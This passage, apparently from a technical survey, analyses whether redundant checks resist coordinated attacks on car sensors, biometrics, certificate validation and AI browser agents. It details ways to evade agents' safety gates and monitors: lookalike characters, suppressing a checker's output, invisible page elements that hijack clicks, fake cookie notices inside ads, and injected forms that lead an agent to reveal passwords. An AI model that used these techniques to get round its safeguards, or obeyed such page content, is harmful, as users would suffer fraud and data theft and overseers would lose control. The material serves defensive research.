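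Newer models do better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. If those attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the rate for Opus 5 would rise to about 74% within 1,000 attempts. The real figure could be far lower if most scenarios can't be broken at all, but 15 attempts are too few to tell.

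These tests cover single models, with or without safeguards, not channels under an agreement rule. Zhang and colleagues simulated an attacker who saw each refusal from their agent and could retry with new tactics up to five times. No unsafe action got through in 200 tasks. At 95% confidence, that result is still consistent with a success rate of up to 2.5% per task, and an attacker with a script could retry many more than five times.

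### Making a joint attack more expensive

Defenders are best off when an attacker must break into two systems that have little in common. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with the 13 root servers of the internet's domain name system, any one of which was meant to be able to keep the service running on its own. Physically attacking all the sites takes nearly 13 times the effort of attacking one. Guessing a separate password for each server also takes effort in proportion to the number of servers. But if all the servers run software with the same back door, an attacker who has broken into one can break into the rest with almost no extra work.

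Littlewood and Strigini don't convert this extra effort into a probability, which would require assumptions about the attackers' resources and what they stand to gain. A designer can still conclude that distant sites withstand a physical attack better than neighbouring ones, and that distance doesn't protect against a shared back door.

Using sensors that rely on different physical principles can similarly make an attack harder. A sticker on the road may deceive a car's camera, but it doesn't change what the motion sensors measure. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2024) show in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* that an attacker may need to falsify other sensor data as well as the images to remain undetected. They also prove that, under certain conditions, an attacker who can falsify both and knows how the vehicle or machine moves can push it into an unsafe state with little chance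 that any anomaly detector will flag the attack.

The other option is a channel outside the attacker's reach. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) tests this in a simulated electricity network where AI agents or other software ask to let solar plants feed in more power. A request is unsafe if it would push the voltage above a limit. The agent and the safety gate both rely on data that the plants report through cloud services. An attacker who falsified those reports got the gate to approve 95% of unsafe requests. Asking the plants for their voltages a second time reduced this only to 94%, because the attacker falsified the second answers too.

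When the gate also checked up to four electricity meters that the attacker couldn't alter, it approved about 3% of unsafe requests. It also rejected 22% of safe ones, though Xia had chosen requests close to the limit.

The meters helped much less when the gate merged their readings with the suspect data into one estimate. With both methods calibrated to reject the same share of safe requests, the merged estimate let through 32% of unsafe requests, while the separate meter check let through 8%. The separate check works like the agreement rule, since a bad meter reading is enough to block the request.

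Xia then let the attacker design attacks against the new gate. One of them got 87% of unsafe requests approved without tampering with the meters. It worked because the gate added each meter's current voltage to a predicted rise, which it calculated partly from the falsified reports. A channel is outside the attacker's reach only if all of its inputs are, so Xia changed the calculation to use the operator's own commands. On a fresh set of cases, attacks designed for the previous version of the gate then succeeded 11% of the time, and attacks designed for the revised version succeeded 20% of the time.

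An accidental error in the network's records could also affect both the meter check and the rest of the system. When the records listed a solar unit on the wrong one of the three electrical phases, the meter check used the wrong label too. The gate then approved 12% of unsafe requests, even with a small trial increase in power to test the prediction.

Extra channels can also create new vulnerabilities. In the motor controller that Gashi and colleagues study, an attacker has to compromise two of the three wires to forge a reading but only one to spy on the machine. Similarly, if an invoice agent checks totals against the user's email, a fraudster has to forge an email too, but anyone who takes over the agent can read the user's messages.

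## Joint attacks on sensors, biometric checks and domain validation

Most experiments that aim one manipulation at several channels concern self-driving cars, whose cameras and lidar view the same road. Such a car can endanger people by missing an obstacle or by braking hard for one that doesn't exist.

Requiring all sensors to agree guards against either missed obstacles or false ones, but not both. If a car drives on only when every sensor detects a clear road, an attacker has to fool all the sensors to hide an obstacle, but can stop the car by making just one sensor detect a false obstacle. If the car brakes only when every sensor detects an obstacle, the attacker can hide a real one by fooling a single sensor.

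### An object that both sensors miss

Designers commonly assumed that nobody could attack every sensor at once, so at least one would be right. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, challenged this by changing the shape of ordinary road objects. A change of shape affects both camera and lidar, whereas a sticker affects mainly the camera.

They used a traffic cone, a bench and a toy car big enough for a child to sit in, and moved the points on each object's surface by about 3.4 cm on average. The 105 people surveyed generally thought the altered cone looked as innocent as the original.

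The detectors came from two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware, which each run a camera detector and a lidar detector separately and combine the results by fixed rules. Cao and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if both detectors missed the object, because no such rule could then recover it. They inserted each object digitally into 100 recorded street scenes, seven metres ahead of the car, which is roughly the braking distance at 25 miles per hour. The systems had detected the unaltered object in every scene. Both detectors missed the altered cone and the altered bench in all 100 scenes, and the altered toy car in 91 to 97, depending on the pair of detectors.

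Random dents of about the same size made both detectors miss the cone in only 8% of scenes, so testing only accidental damage would have greatly underestimated what an attacker could do. When the researchers let each point move only half a centimetre in any direction, instead of two, their chosen shapes still succeeded in 76% of scenes.

The physical evidence is more limited. Cao and colleagues printed the altered cone at about a seventh of its real size and recorded it with a phone camera and a real lidar at 20 positions on a model road. Both detectors missed the altered cone at 18 positions and a normal cone at one. With so few trials, the true miss rate for the altered cone could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. A second pair of detectors, which the researchers hadn't designed the cone to fool, missed it at 17 positions but also missed the normal cone at four.

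Their only full-size test involved lidar alone. The lidar detector found an altered 75 cm cube in one of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for an ordinary box. In a driving simulator, an Apollo car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for the normal cone in another 100. The runs used the same road and cone with slight random variations, so they are closer to one test repeated many times than to 100 separate tests.

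Smoothing the sensor data reduced the attack's success rate against the Apollo detectors to 66% without making normal cones harder to detect. Retraining a camera detector on altered objects reduced the success rate for the bench to 69%. Attackers who know about such a defence can often design around it, so their success rates may be higher.

### When one sensor is enough

Newer driving systems often feed camera and lidar data into one neural network, which merges them before deciding what is on the road. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked six such detectors through the camera alone, using a printed pattern to alter the image.

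Putting the pattern on an object cut the six detectors' average confidence that the object was there from 0.728 to 0.156, on a scale from 0 to 1. Confidence fell sharply for all six. It fell from 0.955 to 0.095 for a detector with no lidar, so having lidar helped only a little. A pattern on the road surface, meant to hide anything nearby, worked on just two of the six detectors and hardly affected the other four. For one of the two, a standard accuracy score, on which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.824 to 0.353.

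These results come from 375 recorded frames. In a partly physical test, Cheng and colleagues replaced the front camera image in 30 frames with photographs of real people near a printed pattern, and kept the recorded lidar data. The average confidence for three pedestrians fell from 0.672 to 0.217. These average scores don't measure the share of attacks that succeeded.

The pattern didn't alter the lidar data, which still showed the pedestrians, so it couldn't have changed the output of a separate lidar detector. The network's method of merging the two sources failed. Xia's electricity-network gate had the same weakness when it merged trusted and suspect readings.

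Attackers can also succeed by falsifying lidar alone. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes a lidar attack that compromised all eight perception algorithms tested, including some that merge lidar with camera data.

### Vehicle tests since 2025

Recent work suggests that sensors often contribute unequally. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five systems that merge camera and radar data, two for detecting objects and three for estimating distance. The tests applied eight changes to the camera images, such as blur and lens distortion, and three to the radar data. They all used recorded drives and altered one sensor at a time.

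The camera changes severely degraded both tasks, while the radar changes did much less harm. Zhou and colleagues attribute this mainly to how heavily the networks rely on the detailed camera data. A car with two sensors may therefore depend mostly on one. Zhou and colleagues left simultaneous attacks to future research, so their results don't show how often both sensors would fail together. They recommend that systems compare the two sensors and have a fallback for when one degrades.

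In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) faked a car or pedestrian by adding its picture to a recorded camera image and placing a cluster of lidar points at the same location. The system reported the false object in 342 of 400 scenes (85.5%): 176 of 200 with cars and 166 of 200 with pedestrians.

The false objects came from real recordings, so the system was in much the same position as an invoice agent reading a fraudster's page. The data in both channels were consistent with an object, and the system reported one. Khan and Hasan simulated the sensor readings and left the physical attack to future work, so the experiment doesn't show that an attacker could deliver such data to a moving car. To do so, an attacker would have to place both signals correctly within tens of milliseconds of each other.

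It's also unclear how much the matching picture mattered. The final detector in their system, PointPillars, was designed to work from lidar points and might have accepted many of the false clusters without the picture. Measuring the effect of agreement between the two inputs would require repeating the test with the lidar points alone and with the picture alone.

Adding radar may make a joint attack harder, but it doesn't rule one out. Cao and colleagues suggested radar as a defence, but warned that changing an object's shape can affect radar too. *Safety in Embodied AI* reports a 2024 study in which Li and colleagues used a single object to attack camera, lidar and radar together.

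The same surface influences both visible-light and infrared images, although the two cameras seem like a more independent pair because one records mainly reflected light and the other can record heat. *CDUPatch* (2025) describes a patch that hid a car from both kinds of detector in physical tests, from several angles and against different backgrounds. The effect varied with the patch's size, the distance and the viewing angle.

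Another approach disrupts the alignment between the visible and infrared images of an object, which interferes with a network that expects to find the object at matching positions. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) criticizes earlier patches as too conspicuous and proposes a camouflaged one that works this way. A separate check for mismatched positions might catch such an attack.

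Researchers have tested few of these possibilities on real vehicles. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 peer-reviewed studies of attacks on vehicle perception and listed only seven that target sensor fusion. Most of the 48 relied on simulation or recorded data. Sixteen proposed fusion as a defence, often without evidence that it would withstand a coordinated attack. Fusion can still help against some manipulations. *COMMIT* (Huang, Chu and colleagues) proved greater robustness for some fused detectors than for single-sensor ones.

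### Faking one trait or all of them

Rodrigues and colleagues (2009), Johnson and colleagues (2010) and Biggio and colleagues (2012) found that an impostor could fool a system that checks both a fingerprint and a face by faking only one of them. Early designers had assumed that the impostor would have to fake both. Biggio and colleagues confirmed the weakness using actual fakes of faces and fingerprints, but also found that assuming a perfect fake, as earlier work had done, could overstate the danger.

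How much an attacker gains from one fake depends on how the system combines the checks. Suppose two checks each give a score. On each check, genuine users average 0.8 and impostors 0.3, and the scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. One system accepts anyone whose average score is at least 0.55. A stricter system requires both scores to be at least 0.55.

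| | Averaged scores | Both must pass |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine users rejected | 0.02% | 1.2% |
| Ordinary impostors accepted | 0.02% | 0.004% |
| Impostors accepted with a perfect copy of one trait | 50% | 0.6% |
| Impostors accepted with perfect copies of both | 99.98% | 98.8% |

In ordinary use, averaging face and fingerprint scores rejects far fewer genuine users, as in NIST's tests, and still admits almost no impostors. But a perfect copy of a fingerprint raises the average so much that an impostor with an unconvincing face passes half the time.

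The strict rule holds up much better against one fake, but it gives less protection than the product of the two error rates predicts. Once the fingerprint check almost always passes, the only obstacle is the face check, which wrongly accepts 0.6% of impostors. That is about 160 times the rate at which the strict rule accepts ordinary impostors. The two checks' errors are independent throughout the example, and the rate rises only because the impostor has made one check nearly useless.

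An impostor who fakes both traits defeats either system. But an impostor who has copied a fingerprint still needs a separate fake for the face, whereas a single altered cone affects both of a car's sensors. Using two traits can therefore add real work for the attacker, unless the same theft or data leak supplies both.

### Several weak detectors

Image classifiers face a similar threat from adversarial examples, which are images with small changes chosen to produce a wrong label. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) asked whether several weak defences could combine into a strong one. They tested three combinations on standard sets of handwritten digits and small colour photographs, using only digital attacks by an attacker who knew exactly how the defences worked. From each set, they took 100 test images and kept those the classifier labelled correctly.

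One combination used three detectors developed by different groups and applied an agreement rule, accepting an image only if all three detectors passed it. To fool the classifier alone, the attacker had to change an image by an average of 0.11, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes in its pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. Fooling the classifier and all three detectors took 0.18, about 60% more, but He and colleagues say that a person still couldn't see the change.

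They also designed images to beat one detector and counted how often the same images beat the others. The table names each detector after the first author of the paper that proposed it.

| Detector the attacker aimed at | Gong detector fooled | Metzen detector fooled | Feinman detector fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | 100% |

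These are conditional error rates for images that an attacker chose. The Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds imply that between 43% and 51% of the images aimed at the Metzen detector fooled all three detectors, although the attacker hadn't tried to fool the other two. At most 18% of the images aimed at the Feinman detector fooled all three. The Feinman detector therefore added little protection against images made for either of the others, although those two together stopped most of the images made for it.

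Another system combined a general classifier for handwritten digits with 20 specialists, each covering some of the digits. Its designers expected that an attacker couldn't fool all the relevant classifiers at once. For every test image, He and colleagues found a change that made the general classifier and all the relevant specialists agree on a wrong digit. The changes were 81% larger than those needed to fool a single classifier.

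The last combination compared the classifier's answers for the original image, a smoothed version and a version with fewer colours, and raised an alarm if they differed too much. The attacker beat it on every test image. Compared with beating the colour reduction alone, this took a 23% larger change for digits but a smaller one for photographs (0.601 compared with 0.945). An image that beats the combination should normally beat its parts too, so the search probably hadn't found the smallest change that would beat the colour reduction.

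*ATHENA* (2020) is more optimistic about weak defences. It trains many classifiers on differently transformed images and combines their outputs, for example by majority vote. It argues that two or three transformations are unlikely to work against every attack, but that a larger and more varied set can cover the attacks that a smaller set misses. The result for the 20 specialists shows that having many defences isn't enough on its own against an attacker who can optimize against the whole set. Extra defences can still make the attacker change the image more, which matters if a larger change would be noticeable or if something limits its size, but a fraudster who writes the whole invoice page has no such limit.

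### Checking a domain from several places

Certificate authorities use a form of agreement rule across the public internet. They issue the certificates that let a browser confirm it has reached the real server for a domain, such as a bank's website. Before issuing one, an authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, for instance by asking the applicant to post a particular value on the site. An attacker who falsifies internet routes can divert this check to another server and pass it. SwissSign, a certificate authority, says research at Princeton University showed such attacks were feasible and prompted the industry to act.

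The CA/Browser Forum (2024), where certificate authorities and browser makers set the rules, proposed in a ballot that authorities repeat the domain validation check from several network locations. To get a certificate, an attacker then has to divert traffic from enough of those locations at once. Since 15 September 2025, authorities have had to refuse a certificate if too few locations agree, according to SSL Insights' *What Is MPIC (Multi-Perspective Issuance Corroboration) and Why Does It Matter?*

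The requirements have since become stricter. The rule that took effect on 15 March 2026, quoted in Bonjean's *Clarification on multiple RIR requirement for MPIC* (2026), requires at least three remote locations in addition to the authority's main one. The remote locations that agree must lie in the service regions of at least two of the registries that allocate internet addresses. According to SwissSign, the minimum rises to four remote locations in June 2026 and five in December.

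The rule text in *Multi-Perspective Issuance Corroboration* counts locations as separate only if they are at least 500 km apart. Traffic from the locations needs to take different routes to the domain, and distance, though easy to check, doesn't guarantee that. Two distant data centres may depend on the same network operator, and a false route could divert traffic from both. No choice of locations helps if the attacker has taken over the domain's own web server, because every check then reaches that server and gets the attacker's answer.

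SSL Insights explains that the rule requires only a minimum number of locations to agree, so that harmless network problems don't block genuine applicants. This tolerance also makes an attack easier, because the attacker doesn't have to fool every location.

To see how tolerance and dependence interact, suppose there is one main location and four remote ones, and a false route diverts each of them 30% of the time on average. In the first case, the five diversions are independent. In the second, half the attackers are well placed in the network and divert each location 55% of the time, while the rest do so 5% of the time. Diversions are independent within each group. The table gives the chance that an attack obtains a certificate.

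| Rule | Independent diversions | Well-placed and badly placed attackers |
|---|---|---|
| All five must agree | 0.24% | 2.5% |
| The main location and at least three of four remote ones must agree | 2.5% | 10.8% |

If errors at different locations are independent, allowing one remote location to disagree raises the combined error rate about tenfold. Differences between attackers raise the rate at which all locations are wrong together by about the same factor, even though each location's average error rate stays at 30%.

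SwissSign notes that Let's Encrypt and Google Trust Services already use the method for millions of certificates. This shows that the method is practical at scale, but not how many route hijacks it would stop, since most applicants are presumably genuine. To measure that, researchers have to divert traffic to domains they control, or simulate doing so, and record which locations the same false route affects.

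*Multi-Perspective Issuance Corroboration* sets no maximum number of validation attempts, but it forbids authorities from counting agreement from an earlier attempt. An attacker must therefore divert enough locations during the same attempt, rather than one today and another tomorrow.

### Dependence or a weak fusion rule

Cheng and colleagues' camera attack left the lidar data unchanged, so it is not evidence against independence. The same applies when an impostor passes an averaged biometric check with one fake. In both cases, the untouched channel could have blocked the false result if the system had required a separate decision from it.

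The altered cone and the three fooled image detectors are stronger evidence against a product bound calculated from ordinary error rates, because every channel had to fail and did. Whether the failures are still correlated once the attacker has chosen a manipulation is a separate question. Both vehicle detectors missed the altered cone in every recorded scene, so each had an error rate of 100%, and the product of the two rates was also 100%.

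The toy car results don't settle whether the detectors failed independently either. In the hardest case for the attacker, both detectors missed the toy car in 91% of scenes, so each must have missed it in at least 91%. The product of their rates could be anywhere from about 83% to just over 91%, and the joint rate of 91% falls inside this range. The failures could therefore have been independent, and a vehicle relying on these two detectors would still have hit the toy car about nine times in ten.

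## Joint attacks on agents that read screens and web pages

Cao and colleagues had to reshape a solid object to fool a car's camera and lidar together. A browser agent's screenshot and accessibility tree both come from the web page's code, so an attacker only has to edit the page to fool both channels. Zhang and colleagues stated the product bound for their evidence-carrying agent and tested the agent against attacks on single checkers and on pairs of them.

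### How the evidence-carrying agent decides

The agent's language model reads the page and proposes an action, such as clicking "Pay now". Before the agent may act, every fact on a list written in advance for that kind of action must hold. For a click, a control with that label must exist at that position, fit the user's task and come from a safe source. Zhang and colleagues wrote lists of three or four facts for each of five actions (clicking, typing, opening a web address, sending and extracting data).

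The DOM parser, the text reader and the accessibility checker look for these facts without using the model. They report their findings as *evidence records*, which Zhang and colleagues call certificates. Each record lists the type of fact, its value, place on the page and source, the checker that issued the record, the confidence, the time and a trust label. For example, the text reader might report the words "Pay Vendor A" with a confidence of 0.93 and an "untrusted" label. This record confirms only that the words appear on the page, and doesn't authorize a payment to Vendor A.

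A fixed program, the gate, compares the list with the records. It allows the action if acceptable records support every fact on the list. If the evidence is incomplete but the user could undo the action, the gate asks the user. It blocks the action if the evidence contradicts it, or if the list requires the records to show where the information came from and they don't. The gate doesn't use the model's account of the page, so the model can't authorize a payment by confidently misreading the total.

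To test the gate's logic, Zhang and colleagues replayed 7,488 tasks for which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had proposed actions. The gate stopped all 4,805 unsafe actions. It stopped none of them when the researchers let the model issue its own records, ignored the trust labels or removed facts from the lists. Because the researchers supplied correct records, the replay shows that the gate follows its rule but does not test whether the checkers are accurate.

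GPT-5.4, used as a judge instead of the gate, allowed 99% of unsafe actions, and the best of four stricter versions still allowed 79%. One version took the majority of five answers from the same model and allowed 88%, compared with 85% for a single answer in a structured format. The five answers evidently shared many errors, as the copies of one model did in Bhardwaj and colleagues' trials.

### A sum over facts and a product over checkers

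Zhang and colleagues' first proposition, the sum of risks mentioned earlier, limits the probability that the gate allows an action because of an unsupported claim:

P(wrongly allowed) ≤ δ_list + δ_code + ε₁ + ε₂ + …

Here δ_list is the probability that the list omits a fact that matters, and δ_code is the probability that a programming fault lets the action bypass the gate. Each ε is the probability that the gate accepts false evidence for one of the unsupported facts. If the list is complete and nothing bypasses the gate, the action can go ahead only if the gate accepts false evidence for at least one of those facts. The probability that at least one of these events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent.

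An incomplete list could easily be the largest of these risks. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write lists for 12 new tools and compared them with 50 facts identified by experts. The model reproduced 46% of the facts exactly, or 88% counting looser matches. Testers who looked for omissions raised this to 96%, and experts added the rest.

Zhang and colleagues estimate δ_list from the share of missing facts, but δ_list is the probability that an action's list is incomplete, which can be higher. After the testers' repairs, two of the 50 facts (4%) were still missing. If those two facts belonged to different tools, two of the 12 tools (17%) had an incomplete list.

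The second proposition applies the product bound to the ε for a single fact. It multiplies the error rates of only the checkers that issue a record about that fact. If the checkers' errors are dependent, ε can exceed the product, and a designer who puts the product into the sum will then underestimate the risk of the whole action.

### When a checker issues no record

The gate's rule is weaker than the agreement rule. For facts about where content came from, the gate requires at least one trusted record and no untrusted records, so a checker that issues no record doesn't block the action.

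Each checker that reports nothing removes a factor from the product of error rates, so an attacker may not have to fool a checker if they can keep it from reporting. For example, putting a false claim inside an image could leave the text reader as the only checker with anything to report.

Suppose that, for a false fact, each of three checkers issues a trusted record with probability t, no record with probability s, and an untrusted record otherwise. If they act independently, the gate accepts the fact with probability

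(t + s)³ − s³

The first term is the probability that no checker objects. The second subtracts the probability that all three are silent, since the gate needs at least one trusted record. With t at 1%, the gate accepts one false fact in a million if the checkers are never silent. If each is silent 5% of the time, it accepts 91 in a million. If an attacker can raise that to 50%, it accepts about 7,700 in a million. The checkers are independent in all three cases, and each issues false records at the same rate.

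In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues describe the gate even more loosely. It accepts a fact if one matching record has enough confidence and a trusted label, and the description doesn't include a veto for untrusted records. An attacker then needs to fool only one checker, so the safe limit is the sum of the three error rates, 3%, rather than their product.

An attack doesn't always get through when a checker reports nothing. In a set of 600 tasks, the researchers removed either the text reader's or the accessibility checker's records. The gate then refused harmless tasks that needed those records and still blocked every unsafe action. It apparently requires a particular kind of evidence for some facts. However, the researchers built these tasks to find out which kinds of evidence the agent needs, not to exploit a silent checker.

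### Attacks on one checker at a time

The attacks on individual checkers described earlier were also run against the full gate. Of 1,500 attacks across 15 types, 15% got through before Zhang and colleagues made four repairs to the checkers.

| Attack | Checker | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The page's code gives a false origin for its content | DOM parser | Cross-check the stated origin |
| Characters that look like others, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a" | Text reader | Look them up in Unicode's data on easily confused characters |
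| Lookalike characters drawn in an image | Text reader | Compare a compact fingerprint of the image's appearance |
| Accessibility entries that match nothing on the page | Accessibility checker | Compare the entries with the DOM |

After the repairs, none of 1,700 attacks, spanning 17 types, got through. Two of those types were variants the researchers added during the repairs, so the before and after figures don't cover exactly the same attacks. Since each type fooled its checker either every time or never, the 1,700 attacks are more like 17 separate results, and the upper confidence limit of 0.22% that Zhang and colleagues calculate is weak evidence about new types of attack.

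Four attack types still fooled the accessibility checker every time. Two gave content a false trust flag, one gave it a false role, and one gave it a false name.

The researchers also removed individual repairs. Without the image fingerprint, lookalike characters drawn in an image fooled the text reader in all 100 cases, and all 100 passed the full gate. The other checkers gave no protection. Because the attack targeted only the text reader, the others must have been silent or have issued trusted records of their own.

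Without the comparison with the DOM, false accessibility entries passed the accessibility checker in all 100 cases but passed the gate in only 25. The other channels' protection can therefore vary greatly between attacks, even when the gate has the same number of checkers.

Another test ran the whole system on 60 harmless tasks and 140 unsafe ones. Half of the unsafe tasks hid a command for the agent in the content. The other half were false-belief attacks, which give no command but lead the agent to believe that an action is justified, for example by making a fraudulent site look official. None of the 140 attacks succeeded, and the agent completed every harmless task.

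When the gate used only one channel, 40% of the false-belief attacks got through. Zhang and colleagues cite their appendix on joint attacks for this figure, but it isn't there, and they don't say which channel the gate used. If each of three channels had let through 40% independently, four or five of the 70 attacks should have passed all three. None did, which suggests that another channel was much better at catching these attacks, or that the channels failed on different ones. Error rates for each channel could help decide between these explanations.

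The repairs also don't protect the parser if an attacker can alter the metadata it relies on. Zhang and colleagues made 1,093 altered versions of 200 unsafe tasks. None of the 493 that changed the content, for instance with invisible characters, got past the parser, but 428 (71%) of the 600 that removed or renamed metadata fields did. The researchers point out that an attacker would need to have compromised the surrounding infrastructure to alter these fields. An agent's designer therefore has to protect them by other means.

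### Joint tests that could only match the product

To examine the independence assumption, Zhang and colleagues combined attacks on two channels. Against repaired checkers, they tried three pairs, with 100 cases each:

- a false origin in the code with lookalike characters in the image
- a hidden element in the code with text laid over the image
- a false origin in the code with an extra accessibility entry

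None of the 300 attempts got through, but all 100 did in the joint attack described earlier, which combined a false trust flag in the accessibility tree with lookalike characters aimed at an unrepaired text reader.

As the researchers say, both results match the product of the separate error rates, but no other result was possible because the two Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds are equal at these error rates. The table adds a hypothetical pair for comparison.

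| Test | Separate error rates | Product | Lowest possible joint rate | Highest possible joint rate | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three pairs, repaired checkers | 0% and 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 of 300 |
| One pair, unrepaired checkers | 100% and 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100 of 100 |
| Imaginary pair | 50% and 50% | 25% | 0% | 50% | – |

A checker that always fails or never fails can't fail more often when another one does. So the results would have been the same if the checkers had been independent, completely dependent, where the joint failure rate equals the smaller of the two error rates, or anything in between. Only a test like the imaginary one, with attacks that fool each checker some of the time, could have distinguished these cases.

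The 25 false accessibility entries that passed the gate don't help either, even though 25% is an intermediate rate, because the accessibility checker failed every time. The joint failure rate therefore had to equal the rate at which the rest of the gate let the attack through.

Another problem with the test of unrepaired checkers is that it doesn't show that the attacker had to fool two channels. The lookalike characters had already passed the gate in all 100 cases without any attack on the accessibility tree, so adding the false trust flag couldn't raise that rate.

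The zeros leave some doubt as well, because a checker that resisted 100 attacks may still have a small error rate. Suppose two repaired checkers each fail on one attack in 200, always the same ones. Then 300 joint attacks would produce no joint failures about 22% of the time, so that many trials can't show whether such rare errors are independent.

### The case for hardening each channel

Zhang and colleagues accept that their product bound no longer applies if one attacker controls the page's code, the pixels, the accessibility tree and the browser's record of where the page came from. They conclude that designers must make each channel hard to fool and not just rely on their independence. Their tests support this conclusion, though not the product bound, because repairing the text reader stopped an attack that had always passed the gate.

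The Fréchet–Hoeffding limits support it too. If no attack can fool the text reader more than 1% of the time, and the gate always requires the text reader's confirmation, then no attack can push the joint failure rate above 1%. The confirmation requirement matters because, under Zhang and colleagues' rule, an attacker might get round a well-hardened checker by suppressing its output.

*Safety in Embodied AI* reports that when a network merges several inputs, training it on attacks against one channel can make it less robust to attacks on the others. The researchers who found this effect propose training on attacks against several channels. A DOM parser and a text reader are separate programs, so retraining one wouldn't affect the other in this way.

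But a repair can make separate programs less independent. The accessibility checker now compares its entries with the DOM, which exposes any entry that exists only in the accessibility tree. If an attacker adds a false button to the page's code, the browser will normally add it to the tree too, and the comparison will find a match. The repair therefore works best against an attacker who can alter the tree but not the page.

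### Changes between the check and the click

Even if every channel reads the page correctly, the page can change before the agent acts. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured the delay between an agent's screenshot and its click. Over ten desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, the delay averaged 6.5 seconds and ranged from 3.2 to 13.2 seconds.

Xu assumed an attacker who can run ordinary software on the same desktop, such as a malicious browser extension, but can't alter the agent. One second after the screenshot, the attacker did one of the following:

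- opened a new window, which was a banner in the corner, a dialog box or an overlay that filled the screen
- raised a hidden window directly over the "Place Order" button
- switched on a transparent element in the web page, which intercepted the click and sent the order form to the attacker

Without a defence, the full-screen overlay redirected 30 of 45 clicks, while the banners and dialog boxes redirected none. The raised window and the transparent element each succeeded in all 45 trials.

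The defence takes another screenshot just before the click and applies three checks, which Xu calls layers. One compares a small square around the click with the same square in the earlier screenshot, another compares the rest of the screen, and the last looks for new windows with suspicious titles. The click goes ahead only if no layer finds a change, so this is an agreement rule for the claim that the screen is still the same.

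The defence stopped all 135 trials with new windows and all 45 with a raised window. Half of these 180 trials involved the banners and dialog boxes that hadn't redirected any clicks in the first place. The defence missed the transparent element in 44 of 45 trials, and the one alarm came from an unrelated browser animation. The element changes no pixels and opens no window, so none of the layers could detect it.

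The table shows how often the two screenshot comparisons missed each attack.

| Attack | Trials | Missed near the click | Missed on the rest of the screen | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New window | 135 | 105 | 0 | 0 |
| Raised window | 45 | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Change to the page's code | 45 | 45 | 44 | 44 |
| All attacks | 225 | 150 (67%) | 89 (40%) | 44 (20%) |

Over all 225 trials, the product of the two miss rates is 26%, higher than the joint rate of 20%, so a tester who looked only at the bottom row would find that the product bound holds. But an attacker who changes only the page's code would still succeed 98% of the time. The bound holds overall because each comparison catches many of the other attacks that its counterpart misses, and this attacker has no reason to use those attacks.

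The check for new windows didn't change these totals because the two screenshot comparisons already caught all 180 of the other attacks, and none of the three layers detects invisible changes to a page. Xu found that the layers also missed invisible changes when GPT-4o and Qwen3.6-plus were the agents.

Xu proposes adding a check of the page's code, and *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes one for browser agents. It monitors the page for added or removed elements, altered text and changed attributes, such as a link's address. It also monitors element sizes, because an attacker can change what lies under the click without altering the DOM's structure. Xu's transparent element grows from nothing to the size of the whole page when it appears, so the size monitor should detect it.

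A monitor inside the page can't detect a window that another program opens on top of the browser, so a desktop agent needs both kinds of check. Xu's attacker might also be able to interfere with the page monitor, since a malicious extension can already alter the page.

### One edit that changes both the screenshot and the page text

Some attacks need no precise timing, because the page is deceptive from the start. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* describes an advertisement that contains a fake cookie notice. A checker that reads the DOM can recognize ordinary banner advertisements, because their standard code includes the word "Advertisement". More elaborate advertisements can contain their own page elements, which lets the fake notice replace that label in the DOM, so the checker no longer recognizes the advertisement.

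In this attack, one advertisement can cause problems for both a code check and a separate model that checks the screenshot. A person can easily see that the notice sits inside an advertisement, but getting the model to detect this without also blocking harmless clicks proved difficult.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training*, measured what an attack gains from altering both the screenshot and the accessibility tree that a web agent reads. They used one copy of Google's Gemma-3-27B-IT as the agent and another as the attacker. The attacker added elements such as fake error messages and forms to the page, trying to get the agent to reveal private data such as passwords. The researchers gave the agent the altered tree with a clean screenshot, the altered screenshot with a clean tree, or both altered versions. Each condition had 1,000 attempts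 over 125 simple web tasks.

| What the attack altered | Attempts in which the agent revealed private data |
|---|---|
| Accessibility tree only | 24.1% |
| Screenshot only | 34.4% |
| Both | 35.7% |

Altering both the screenshot and the accessibility tree worked hardly any better than altering the screenshot alone, and the 1.3-percentage-point difference could be due to chance. A clean accessibility tree gave the agent little protection against a deceptive screenshot. The agent received both inputs, but no rule required them to agree.

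An agreement rule could have helped when the researchers altered only one input, because the two inputs would have contradicted each other. But that contradiction was artificial. When someone edits a real page, the browser produces a screenshot and an accessibility tree that both contain the fake form. Liu and colleagues point out that the two always agree under their attack, so comparing them wouldn't have exposed it.

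These figures allow a rough estimate of the overlap, though they aren't per-channel error rates, since one model read both inputs and could be misled through either. Suppose an attack on both inputs succeeds exactly when it would have succeeded through at least one of them alone. The share of attempts that would succeed through each input alone is then 24.1% + 34.4% − 35.7%, or 22.8%. If the two were independent, it would be 24.1% × 34.4%, or 8.3%. The assumption about joint attacks is strong, because a clean input may have made the agent more cautious in the single-input tests, so the true overlap could be quite different.

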